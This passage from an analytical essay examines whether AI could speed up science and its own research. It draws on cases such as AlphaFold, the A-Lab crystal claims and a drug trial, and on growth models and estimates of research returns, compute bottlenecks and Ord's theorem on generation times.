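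Safety margins can make a design much more likely to work. Suppose a design relies on 20 guesses about chemistry, each with a 90 percent chance of being right. If the design needs all of them to be right, it works about 12 percent of the time. Adding a back-up for each guess, also with a 90 percent chance of working, raises that to about 82 percent. But this assumes that the back-ups fail independently, and a simulation that is wrong about one bond may be wrong about its back-up for the same reason.

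The commenter also quoted a passage from Drexler that helps both sides. Drexler says that engineers can succeed with incomplete knowledge if they design cautiously. But he adds that nobody calculates the strength of a particular steel from the laws of physics. Engineers pull a sample until it breaks, or look up the strength in a table of results from earlier tests.

### What simulations leave out

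Simulation can't easily replace such tests. Physicists know the equations that govern the electrons in a molecule, but solving them takes a lot of computation. Suppose a computer describes where one electron might be with a coarse grid of 1,000 points. For two electrons it needs a number for every combination of positions, which is a million numbers, and for ten electrons it needs 10³⁰.

Chemists therefore use approximations. The most common, density functional theory, tracks only how densely the electrons fill each region of space, which takes far fewer numbers. But the theory contains a term whose exact form nobody knows, so chemists approximate it and judge the approximations partly by comparing their results with measurements. A superintelligence might find much better approximations, but it would still need some way to check them on unfamiliar molecules.

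An early attempt at molecular manufacturing shows how simulations can go wrong. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) recounts how the group around Freitas and Merkle simulated a tool meant to leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool failed four times out of five in one set of simulations, but succeeded every time in a later, more detailed set.

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, tried to do the real experiment. He gave up on diamond after ten months, with only a few blurred images of the surface. One obstacle was that the tip of his microscope sometimes lost its sharp end. On silicon, an operator can restore the tip with a voltage pulse or by pushing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the operator has to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Experimenters learn many details like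 this at the bench and often never write them down, so an AI can't read them.

titotal called this line of research "fairly dead" and guessed that at the current pace a nanofactory would take at least 60 more years, if anyone ever built one. The first judgment was too pessimistic, because by 2026 CBN Nano Technologies was placing carbon pairs reliably, though on silicon and not diamond.

In the comments, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the essay was mostly about human research. He asked what a million superintelligences could do in a few years, and guessed there was a 50 percent chance of some very powerful kind of nanofactory. titotal expected experiments to delay them, because human technicians work at human speed and an automated laboratory would take years to build. Kokotajlo replied that the technicians would only have to follow instructions, and that the laboratory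 might take a year or two.

Both admitted they were guessing. Both expected the machines to need experiments, so their disagreement was about how many they would need and how fast a laboratory could run them.

### AlphaFold and its training data

Both sides cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein's shape largely determines what it does. In 2020 the second version predicted many shapes almost as accurately as laboratories could measure them. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. Google DeepMind (2022) released more than 200 million predicted structures; experimenters had measured 190,000 by then.

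AlphaFold predicts protein shapes successfully, but Google DeepMind trained it on about 100,000 proteins whose structures people had already measured, and it didn't work the shapes out from the laws of physics. John Kendrew determined the first structure in 1958, according to EMBL's *AlphaFold uses open data and AI to discover the 3D protein universe*. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, say that a single structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. At that price, the training data cost about $10 billion. couteiral, in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, estimates that the computing to train AlphaFold2 would cost only about $80,000, not counting the years of research behind it.

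Earlier methods that relied on physical principles, without a similar known structure to work from, were far less reliable and worked only for small proteins. Computers could therefore predict more than the sceptics of 2008 thought, but they did so by learning from half a century of experiments.

Hill and Stein found that the rate at which laboratories measure structures has hardly changed, which suggests that predictions haven't replaced experiments. Scientists often use a prediction as a starting point for interpreting their measurements, which makes the experiment easier. Hill and Stein also warn that experimenters may prefer to keep doing what they trained for, so the steady rate doesn't prove that every experiment was necessary.

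Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared proteins that AlphaFold predicts well with proteins that it predicts badly. They estimate that a full set of good predictions for a protein raised the number of new measurements by 41 percent. The increase came from further work on already measured proteins, for example to see how a protein changes shape or binds to a drug, which a single predicted shape doesn't show. First measurements of new proteins did not increase. The total number of measurements may have stayed the same, because laboratories can shift their effort from badly predicted proteins to well predicted ones.

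Mohnen and Gans also found that laboratories were reporting fewer structures of entirely new types. Future AI systems will learn from these measurements, so they may have less relevant data for predicting the structures of unfamiliar proteins. The predictions also need checking, and *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024) describes how researchers keep comparing them with new measurements to find out where they fail.

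### Predicted crystals and the A-Lab

Crystals are a harder test. Public databases now list about 100,000 compounds that calculations rate as stable, many of which nobody has ever made. In 2023 a team in Berkeley, California, announced that an automated laboratory called the A-Lab was making such compounds by itself:

1. Software picked a compound and proposed a recipe based on published ones.
2. Robots mixed powders and heated them in a furnace.
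3. An instrument shone X-rays at the product, and software worked out from the scattered rays which compounds it contained.
4. If too little of the target had formed, the software changed the recipe and the robots tried again.

According to Chemistry World, the team reported that the A-Lab did 21 experiments a day for 17 days and made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop soon challenged this. With their colleagues, they re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. About two thirds were probably known materials in which two elements share the same positions at random, whereas in the predicted structures each element had its own positions. The two kinds of structure can have very similar X-ray patterns. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, conceded that "a human can perform a higher-quality" analysis,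 VentureBeat reported.

In their 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "new" had meant new to their prediction platform and not necessarily to science. They reanalysed the data by hand, confirmed 36 compounds and found the evidence for four inconclusive. They also removed one compound because it had been included in the software's training data by mistake. The count is now 36 out of 57. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) concludes from this case that such studies should state whether they are reporting a design, a material or a confirmed claim.

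The A-Lab's robots worked well. Its software made mistakes in interpreting the results, which better AI could reduce. But the claim that the materials were new failed, so the A-Lab is weak evidence that AI can predict and make previously unknown materials.

*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, November 2026) reports a stricter test of 34 compounds that the databases list as stable or nearly so. Each compound's elements were melted together with an electric arc to try to form it. Only three new compounds formed with a predicted structure. The databases disagreed about one of these, and the database it was chosen from had predicted the wrong structure. A fourth compound formed a new structure that was not the predicted one. In ten cases, elements mixed at random when they should have occupied separate positions. Some of the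 missing compounds might form by another method, so the test measures only whether a prediction works with a quick, standard recipe.

The success rate depends heavily on the chemistry. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier group that attempted 16 compounds, all from one well-understood family, and made 15. Another group attempted 15 sulfides and selenides and made none of them.

Another obstacle is working out the recipe for making a material. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) reports that materials are now predicted orders of magnitude faster than they are synthesized, and that automated equipment hasn't much changed the overall rate of discovery. Published recipes often leave out important details, and sometimes nobody knows which details matter.

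### Drugs still need trials

A new drug has to pass tests in people, and some of those tests can't be hurried. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for treating a lung disease and to design a molecule, rentosertib, that acts on that target. This took about 18 months. More than four years later, in June 2025, researchers published the results of a mid-stage trial in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients on the highest dose breathed somewhat better, but a trial that small can't establish how well a drug works.

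If the AI had found the molecule in a single day, the project would have reached the same point only about 1.3 times as fast. Companies also have to manufacture the drug, raise money and get permission, so only part of the later four years was spent waiting for patients. A capable AI could shorten some of that other work.

AlphaFold's effects on medicine have also been slow to appear. Hill and Stein found that basic research on proteins with no previously measured structure rose by 15 to 40 percent compared with research on other proteins. They found no such rise in early drug research, though their data are noisy and cover only three years.

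Better drugs could shorten clinical trials. Trials are large mainly because most drugs help only a little, and a small benefit is hard to tell from chance. If a drug's effect is twice as big, a trial needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect it. But researchers would still have to wait for effects that take decades to appear, unless they find an early sign that reliably predicts them.

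### Amdahl's formula

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. Suppose a project spends a share w of its time waiting for experiments and the rest on thinking, and AI makes the thinking s times as fast. Then:

speed-up of the whole project = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

A ten-year project with three years of waiting has a w of 0.3. If the thinking becomes ten times as fast, the seven years of thinking shrink to 0.7 and the project takes 3.7 years, which is 2.7 times as fast. Even with unlimited thinking speed, the project still takes three years, so the most it can speed up is about 3.3 times. The same kind of limit applies to AI research, where researchers wait for experiments to run on computers.

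This calculation assumes that the faster thinker needs just as many experiments. A better thinker might need fewer, because it could skip the ones whose results it can already predict and learn more from the others, which would shorten the waiting time too.

| Speed of thinking | Same experiments | Half as many | A tenth as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as fast | 2.7 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 100 times as fast | 3.3 | 6.4 | 27 |
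| Unlimited | 3.3 | 6.7 | 33 |

The figures show the speedup of the whole project, assuming that waiting time falls in proportion to the number of experiments. Once thinking is fast, making it faster hardly helps, and almost all further gains come from running fewer experiments.

The tests on crystals suggest that a tenfold cut in experiments is realistic in some fields. At the success rate Di Gianluca and colleagues found, a chemist has to try about 11 predicted compounds to get one new one. In the well-understood family, one attempt was nearly always enough. But chemists had spent decades learning how that family behaves, so the later savings depended on earlier experiments.

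Yudkowsky's own argument about information implies a minimum number of tests. If 1,000 recipes are equally likely to be the right one, and each test gives a yes or a no, nobody can count on finding it in fewer than ten tests, however clever they are. This is far better than trying recipes one at a time, which would take about 500 tests on average. One X-ray pattern also gives much more information than a yes or a no, so the minimum can be very low. Getting near it depends on being able to devise such informative experiments.

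A laboratory can also save time by running experiments side by side. With enough equipment, it could test all 1,000 recipes in the time that one test takes. This doesn't work when each experiment depends on the result of the last, as it often does when engineers are finding out why a prototype failed.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a former biologist, suggests treating intelligence as economists treat labour or land. He asks about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much a task gains from a little more of it. An air force with no spare planes gains nothing from another pilot, and a project with plenty of intelligence may similarly be limited by something else. His list of such limits includes data, the speed of the physical world, systems too chaotic to predict far ahead, legal restrictions and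 the laws of physics.

He thinks the returns in biology are high. A few discoveries, mostly of new tools and methods, drive much of the progress, and the same few people often make several of them. Scientists also miss opportunities. They knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes. This suggests that ideas were sometimes scarcer than data.

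Amodei guesses that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He is very sceptical that it could achieve 100 years of progress in one, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time. By Amdahl's formula, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if the remaining waiting takes no more than a tenth of the original total time. Fields where waiting now takes more than that would need fewer or faster experiments. He allows for this, since he expects AI to invent better methods and direct laboratory work as well as analyse data. However, he sells AI, and his estimate is based on his judgment of past discoveries, not on a measured speed-up.

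The same arithmetic applies to Kokotajlo's question about nanofactories. Suppose people would need 60 years to develop one and would spend 30 percent of that time waiting for experiments. Even with unlimited thinking speed, an AI would still have to wait 18 years. If it also needed only a tenth as many experiments, the wait would fall to less than two years. These numbers are guesses, but they show that "a few years" is possible only if the AI can avoid or speed up most of the laboratory work. That would be hard at first, because there is no dataset for molecular machinery comparable to the 100,000 measured structures that AlphaFold learned from.

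## Would each round of improvement speed up the next?

AI research can move faster than research on drugs or nanomachines because its experiments run on computers and many take only hours or days. Self-improvement could compound fastest in software, which can be improved without waiting for new chips. Better software supplies more AI research labour, but each further improvement takes more labour to find, so progress would accelerate only if the first effect were stronger. Most published estimates suggest that it would be slightly stronger once AI did all the research. These estimates are very uncertain, however, and a shortage of chips for experiments could reverse the result.

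### The growth model

The standard model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth. Its central equation is:

increase in A per year = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

For AI research, the symbols have these meanings:

- A is software efficiency, the amount of useful work that software gets out of a given amount of computing.
- L is research labour.
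- δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- λ describes how well extra labour adds up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as much, because they partly duplicate one another's work.
- β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed team improves A by the same percentage every year. If β is positive, the percentage falls as A rises.

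With a fixed number of human researchers and a positive β, growth therefore slows down. AI changes this because it can supply the labour itself. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the argument. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed amount of computing power, C. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

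increase in A per year = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g:

g = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

Only A changes on the right-hand side, so each improvement raises the growth rate if λ is greater than β and lowers it if λ is smaller.

Researchers usually express this condition with the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Each doubling of efficiency also doubles the AI workforce, so when r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than ideas get harder to find.

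Here r always means the ratio, but Ord uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β. The two are easy to confuse because acceleration begins above 1 for both, but their values can differ. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.5.

The model also gives the speed of the acceleration. Since g is proportional to A^(λ−β), it grows at a rate of (λ−β)g, which leads to:

1/g(t) = 1/g(0) − (λ−β)t

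Suppose g starts at 1.1 a year, roughly the recent pace, so that software efficiency about triples each year. If λ−β is 0.5, g rises tenfold in about 1.6 years, and by then software is 100 times as efficient. The formula makes g infinite after 1.8 years, so it must stop being accurate before then. If λ−β is −0.2, g halves in about 4.5 years, during which software becomes 32 times as efficient.

Both examples start from today's pace, but full automation could first cause a large jump. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens, or fragments of text, per day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, and Chan and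 colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten either way. The estimate assumes that an AI good enough to replace a researcher needs no more computing power than current models. It also counts capacity that OpenAI needs for its customers.

Suppose such a workforce initially makes progress ten times as fast, but λ−β is −0.2. Although the pace then halves in less than six months, software becomes 32 times as efficient in that time, which would have taken more than three years at the original pace. The pace takes about four years to fall back to its original level. An intelligence explosion, in the sense of years of progress in months, is therefore possible even if r is below 1. The value of r determines whether progress would keep accelerating after the initial jump.

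In the model, progress means more AI researchers rather than more capable ones, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that under the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If more capable researchers achieve things that no number of weaker ones could, the model understates the value of better AI. But nobody knows how to convert a gain in intelligence into a number of extra researchers.

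### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research input by the number of papers published in each field, and output by estimates of how quickly software had become more efficient. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 percent interval for reinforcement learning runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

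Tadepalli compares their results with other published estimates, including one from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, and one from a study of computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
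| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Only the range for language models, the most relevant field, lies entirely above 1, but it relies on a poor measure of research effort. The measure counts papers on language processing, so it misses work in other fields that language models draw on. The transformer, for example, uses a type of connection between layers that owes much to work on computer vision. If research in these neighbouring fields grew more slowly than research on language processing, the true r would be higher.

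Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, using figures from OpenAI. Each year, its staff grew about 2.3-fold, its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold, and software efficiency roughly tripled. They gave computing two-thirds of the weight because it accounts for about that share of research costs. This gave an r of about 0.96. This method also misses outside research, including the academic work that OpenAI's researchers build on.

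Another problem is that software and computing power grew together. Chan and colleagues note that some of the gains credited to better software may have needed larger training runs to work. If so, r would be lower than the historical estimates when the stock of chips is fixed. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after the first stage of training, and including them would raise r.

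Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's results to calculate how fast a fully automated loop might accelerate. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. If software efficiency takes 4.5 months to double the first time, each later doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast, and progress that would have taken a year at the start takes five weeks.

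That figure is less certain than the estimates of r because it depends on the difference between λ and β. Halving both would leave r unchanged but make the tenfold acceleration take about twice as long. A λ of 1.40 is also doubtful, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Researchers duplicate some of each other's work, which should keep λ at or below 1.

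The calculation also takes Jones's model far outside the conditions it was designed for. Economists have tested the model on economies where research grows by a few percent a year, not on a workforce that grows a thousandfold. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many brilliant researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish.

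### Would experiments run short of chips?

A company that automated its research would gain millions of researchers but no extra chips for their experiments. If research requires labour and experiments in nearly fixed proportions, most of the new labour would be wasted.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, more labour can make up for a shortage of computing, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress, however much labour there is. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They examined how the companies' use of computing per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

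The answer depends on how they define the computing input:

1. In their first model, the input is the total amount of computing for research. σ comes out at 2.58, so labour easily replaces computing. The loop then accelerates if λ exceeds β, as in the simple model.
2. In their second model, the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. σ comes out at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. The loop then accelerates only if β is negative, so that ideas get easier to find.

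Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β implausible, because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

The two results differ because a single calculation became much cheaper while a large experiment became more expensive, since the biggest AI models grew faster than the price of computing fell. Companies bought more computing per employee throughout, which looks like a switch to the cheaper input in the first model and a need for more expensive experiments in the second.

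These data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. That assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

Even if σ is below 1, research may speed up a lot before computing limits it. If labour and computing matter equally at the start, unlimited labour can multiply research output by at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)). This maximum is only twofold when σ is 0.5, but Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a σ of 0.83 and reports a maximum of about 30-fold. Anyone who objects that computing will become a bottleneck therefore needs an estimate of σ to show how much it would limit the speed-up.

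One commenter on Davidson's post argued that σ can't be very low, because the ratio of labour to computing in AI research has varied by orders of magnitude without either input becoming a hard bottleneck. Davidson found this persuasive for total computing, but less so if researchers need to run experiments at close to full size.

In the intermediate case, where σ is exactly 1, computing never sets a fixed ceiling, but extra labour counts for less. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if computing contributes two-thirds of research input, all their estimates of r should be divided by three, which gives about 0.4 to 0.6, too low for acceleration. The optimistic estimates therefore depend on the assumption that AI labour can replace experiments fairly easily.

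Much depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. If a researcher can predict how a change will affect a full-size model from a test that uses a thousandth of the computing power, the company can run a thousand such tests in place of one full-size test. Developers already make such predictions for some properties of models. Whitfill and Wu assume that the benefit of these predictions stays constant, but AI researchers might keep getting better at making them, which would increase the number of useful experiments without any new chips.

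However, some improvements work much better in large models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the efficiency of the first stage of training has risen 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Small experiments might miss such improvements. If the largest training runs stopped growing, new methods might also produce smaller gains than in the past.

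### Would the data run out?

Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers partly avoid this problem by training models on answers that a computer can check. AI research has a similar advantage because an AI can change a training method, run it and measure the result. A lack of data may therefore hinder the software loop less than it hinders abilities that are harder to check.

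Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a dispute about those other abilities. Davidson expects automated researchers to find a much more efficient way of learning that would work in many fields. People show that this is possible, since a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. This comparison slightly overstates how efficiently people learn, because the teenager has already spent years learning how objects and people move.

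Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, replies that some of the necessary data don't exist, because much of what people know about managing a research programme or making chips is not written down. Even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and explained the work aloud, he expects that recording would take months, the first attempt would fail, and learning how to use the material would take months more. He thinks many delays like this would add several years to a fast takeoff.

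Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training exercises for AI models, describes a similar shortage today. His company needs expert attackers to teach a model to resist attacks, but few are available to hire. He warns that rushing the work produces only poor exercises. AI could eventually do some of this expert work, but only in areas where developers can tell good exercises from bad ones.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. The software loop uses the narrow abilities, so AI systems could get better at optimising code at an accelerating rate while their progress in medicine or management depended on slower feedback from the world.

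Data could also limit the loop. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most past progress in algorithms actually came from better selected, higher-quality training data. If so, automated researchers might have less to gain from inventing new algorithms. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this by training models with old and new algorithms on old and new data.

### Tasks that resist automation

The simple model assumes that AI does all the research. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, research could speed up at most tenfold under Amdahl's law, however fast AI did the rest. But the human share could shrink as AI improved, so acceleration depends partly on how quickly it shrinks.

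Tadepalli's model includes this, and in it acceleration lasts only if two conditions hold. AI has to become cheaper to run fast enough to keep expanding the AI workforce, or a fixed workforce will be spread over more and more tasks as AI takes on more of the work. The share of tasks that only people can do also has to fall fast enough, or the growing AI workforce will be held up by the tasks left to people.

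For the second condition, Tadepalli uses the time horizon, which the AI evaluation group METR defines as the length of task a model can complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Since 2023 it has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli estimates from the distribution of lengths among METR's 96 test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work still left to people. Only the growth in the time horizon that comes from software counts, which is slightly less than half of the total.

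The returns on this measure are 3.45, with a 95 percent interval of 0.60 to 8.22. As with r, acceleration requires a value above 1. The returns on efficiency are only 1.07. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs, and both conditions held in 49 percent of them. That share depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. A firmer result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations, which suggests that hard-to-automate tasks may be the smaller obstacle.

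That conclusion relies on the assumption that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. Choosing a promising research direction may take an expert an hour and still be harder for AI than a week of routine programming. The model also leaves out the computing needed for experiments. Tadepalli's efficiency figure is the growth in software efficiency divided by the growth in staff alone. Computing has grown faster than staff, so including it as a research input would push the figure below 1.

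AI may also be useful for only some kinds of improvement, which could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. For example, if the low-level programs that run a model already use half of a chip's capacity, even a perfect AI programmer can only double their efficiency. Progress would speed up while AI made these gains and then slow down again, unless AI had learned to make other kinds of improvement by then.

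Hardware could help where software alone is not enough. In July 2026 Davidson and the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek studied the automation of hardware and software research together. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, automating both fast enough could in principle cause an intelligence explosion even if some tasks were not automated.

Growth could accelerate even if neither software nor hardware would accelerate alone, because improvements in each can speed up the other. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software raises the yearly gain in software by 0.8 percent and the yearly gain in hardware by 0.3 percent, while a 1 percent improvement in hardware raises the yearly gain in hardware by 0.8 percent and in software by 0.3 percent. If only one of them improved, its growth rate would fall, because its yearly gain has to rise by at least 1 percent for each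 1 percent improvement to keep the rate steady. But when both improve by 1 percent, both yearly gains rise by 1.1 percent, so growth accelerates. Factories would still need time to make new chips, so this acceleration would take years to build up.

### Training time and Ord's theorem

Jones's equation treats feedback as continuous, as if every small discovery immediately made all the AI researchers more productive. Some discoveries do this, such as a faster program for running an existing model. But many help only after the company has trained a new model, and the largest training runs can take three months or more.

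Ord therefore models self-improvement as a series of separate rounds, each with its own generation time. He proves that capability becomes infinite in a finite time if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times of infinitely many rounds add up to a finite total.
2. Capability eventually passes every finite level if the rounds continue.

Generation times, in years, of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to two years, so they meet the first condition. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly, and their total has no limit. If the generation time has any minimum, even one second, the first condition fails. Larger gains per round can't compensate. A system that multiplied its capability by a million every three months would still have finite capability at any date.

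In an example the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, AI systems do all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The doublings add up to four years, at which point speed becomes infinite. If no doubling can take less than three months, however, speed doubles every three months from the fourth round on and never becomes infinite.

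| Years from the start | No feedback, doubling every two years | Feedback with a three-month minimum | Feedback with no minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times as fast | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 | 2.8 times | 4 times | 4 times |
| 4 | 4 times | 32 times | Infinite |
| 5 | 5.7 times | 512 times | – |
| 6 | 8 times | 8,192 times | – |

With a minimum generation time, speed never becomes infinite, but it still grows far faster than it would without feedback. Once the generation time reaches three months, the growth rate stops rising and growth becomes exponential, with speed multiplying by 16 each year. Ord thinks a real intelligence explosion might follow a similar course. Growth would accelerate as machines replaced people, continue at a steady machine-driven rate, then level off as it approached some limit. If the gains per round also grew, progress could stay faster than exponential without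 ever becoming infinite.

Ord's theorem therefore counts against predictions of a literal singularity, though he doubts anyone in the field believes in one. It has much less bearing on whether years of progress could fit into months. He notes that even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would bring many of the same dangers.

Training time could still slow an explosion in practice. In the earlier example with λ−β at 0.5, software efficiency doubles about every 23 days once the pace has risen tenfold. If every gain required a three-month training run, each new model would have to be about 16 times as efficient as the last to maintain that pace.

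Daniel Eth and Davidson reply in Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient, so both could get shorter. A company that made training ten times as efficient could train a model as good as its previous one in nine days instead of three months, though it would be tempted to use the full three months to train a better one. It could also keep improving the same model through later stages of training instead of starting again. Chan and colleagues mention this option too, but say it is unclear how far either method can go.

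Ord expects every kind of loop to reach some minimum time per round. An AI can take only seconds to rewrite the program that gives it tools and instructions, but such changes would soon stop producing gains if the model itself stayed the same. He recommends that AI companies report their generation times. He also warns that a few years of measured returns can't show whether growth will become infinite, because that depends on how the returns behave at every later level. Estimates of r have the same uncertainty. Even if r really is 1.5 today, it could fall below 1 as the easier discoveries run out, and it would have to do so before software reached its physical limits.

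### Lossy improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is changing AI research but doesn't expect explosive progress. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that recursive self-improvement needs a closed loop, gains that grow from one model to the next, and no loss of efficiency along the way. He expects friction to keep these conditions from being met, with a larger share of effort wasted or duplicated as a company adds chips and agents. He thinks progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

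Part of this disagreement is about what "recursive self-improvement" means. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) notes that Lambert reserves the term for feedback that makes growth faster than exponential. He accepts that recursive self-improvement in the broad sense is happening, and disputes only that it will accelerate.

The growth model already includes the friction he describes. Repetition among agents lowers λ, and the increasing difficulty of finding improvements raises β. For software efficiency to grow only linearly in a fully automated loop, β would have to equal 1+λ. Since λ should be at most 1, r would then be at most 0.5. This is below every central estimate in the table above, but within the range Ho and Whitfill get after dividing their estimates by three.

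Lambert's point about repetition is still a good reason to distrust the estimates. They are based on human researchers, who read different papers and have different ideas. A million copies of one model may propose the same experiment at the same time. If λ falls as the number of agents rises, past data will overstate the benefit of a huge AI workforce. Developers could reduce the repetition by assigning agents different problems, but nobody has tested this with millions of agents.

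François Chollet, another AI researcher, made a broader case in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that a brain's abilities depend on its body, surroundings and culture, so improving the brain alone would achieve little. He wrote that no individual has designed an intelligence greater than their own, and that if this ever happens, it will be done by a civilisation building on the work of many generations. He also pointed out that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, yet it seems to progress at a roughly linear rate even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially.

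*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* describes other feedback loops that never led to runaway growth. Teachers train better teachers, and faster chips run better chip-design software. A company can also reinvest its profits in research. But if it spends $5 million on a process that saves $300,000 a year, it needs more than 16 years to recover the cost. The savings can fund more research, but each round pays for only a small part of the next.

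These examples show that feedback is often too weak to cause an explosion. They are less persuasive about fully automated AI research because, as in Yudkowsky's Intel example, each product does only a small part of the work of improving itself. More efficient AI software, by contrast, would increase the number of automated researchers in direct proportion.

Chollet's argument about individual brains is also weaker against an AI company than against a single machine. Millions of AI systems that share results and can read most of what people have published would resemble a research community more than a lone genius. They would still need new data from the outside world, so his point about surroundings remains relevant to abilities that AI can't practise on a computer.

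Chollet's evidence from science depends on how one measures progress. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen roughly linearly. A chess rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, as defined by the odds of winning, so the programs' strength has grown exponentially. Software efficiency, the quantity in the growth model, has also grown exponentially. Chollet is right that this growth required rapidly growing inputs, which is why researchers estimate r instead of extending the trend.

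One reader of Interconnects asked Lambert whether the friction was fixed or only the current bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how strong the feedback is now, before full automation, using an index of AI ability from the research group Epoch. On their figures, making software 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. If research has returns of about 1, progress can sustain its own acceleration only if those 6.5 points also multiply research effort by roughly 2.7, or about 15 percent per point.

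Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, the score rose by 16 points. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. Even if they were right and all of the gain came after February 2025, each point would have raised productivity by only 9 percent on average. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains, so the true figure is probably lower. But AI was becoming more useful for research over this period, so the latest points may have added more than the earlier ones.

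## How much of AI research do AI systems already do?

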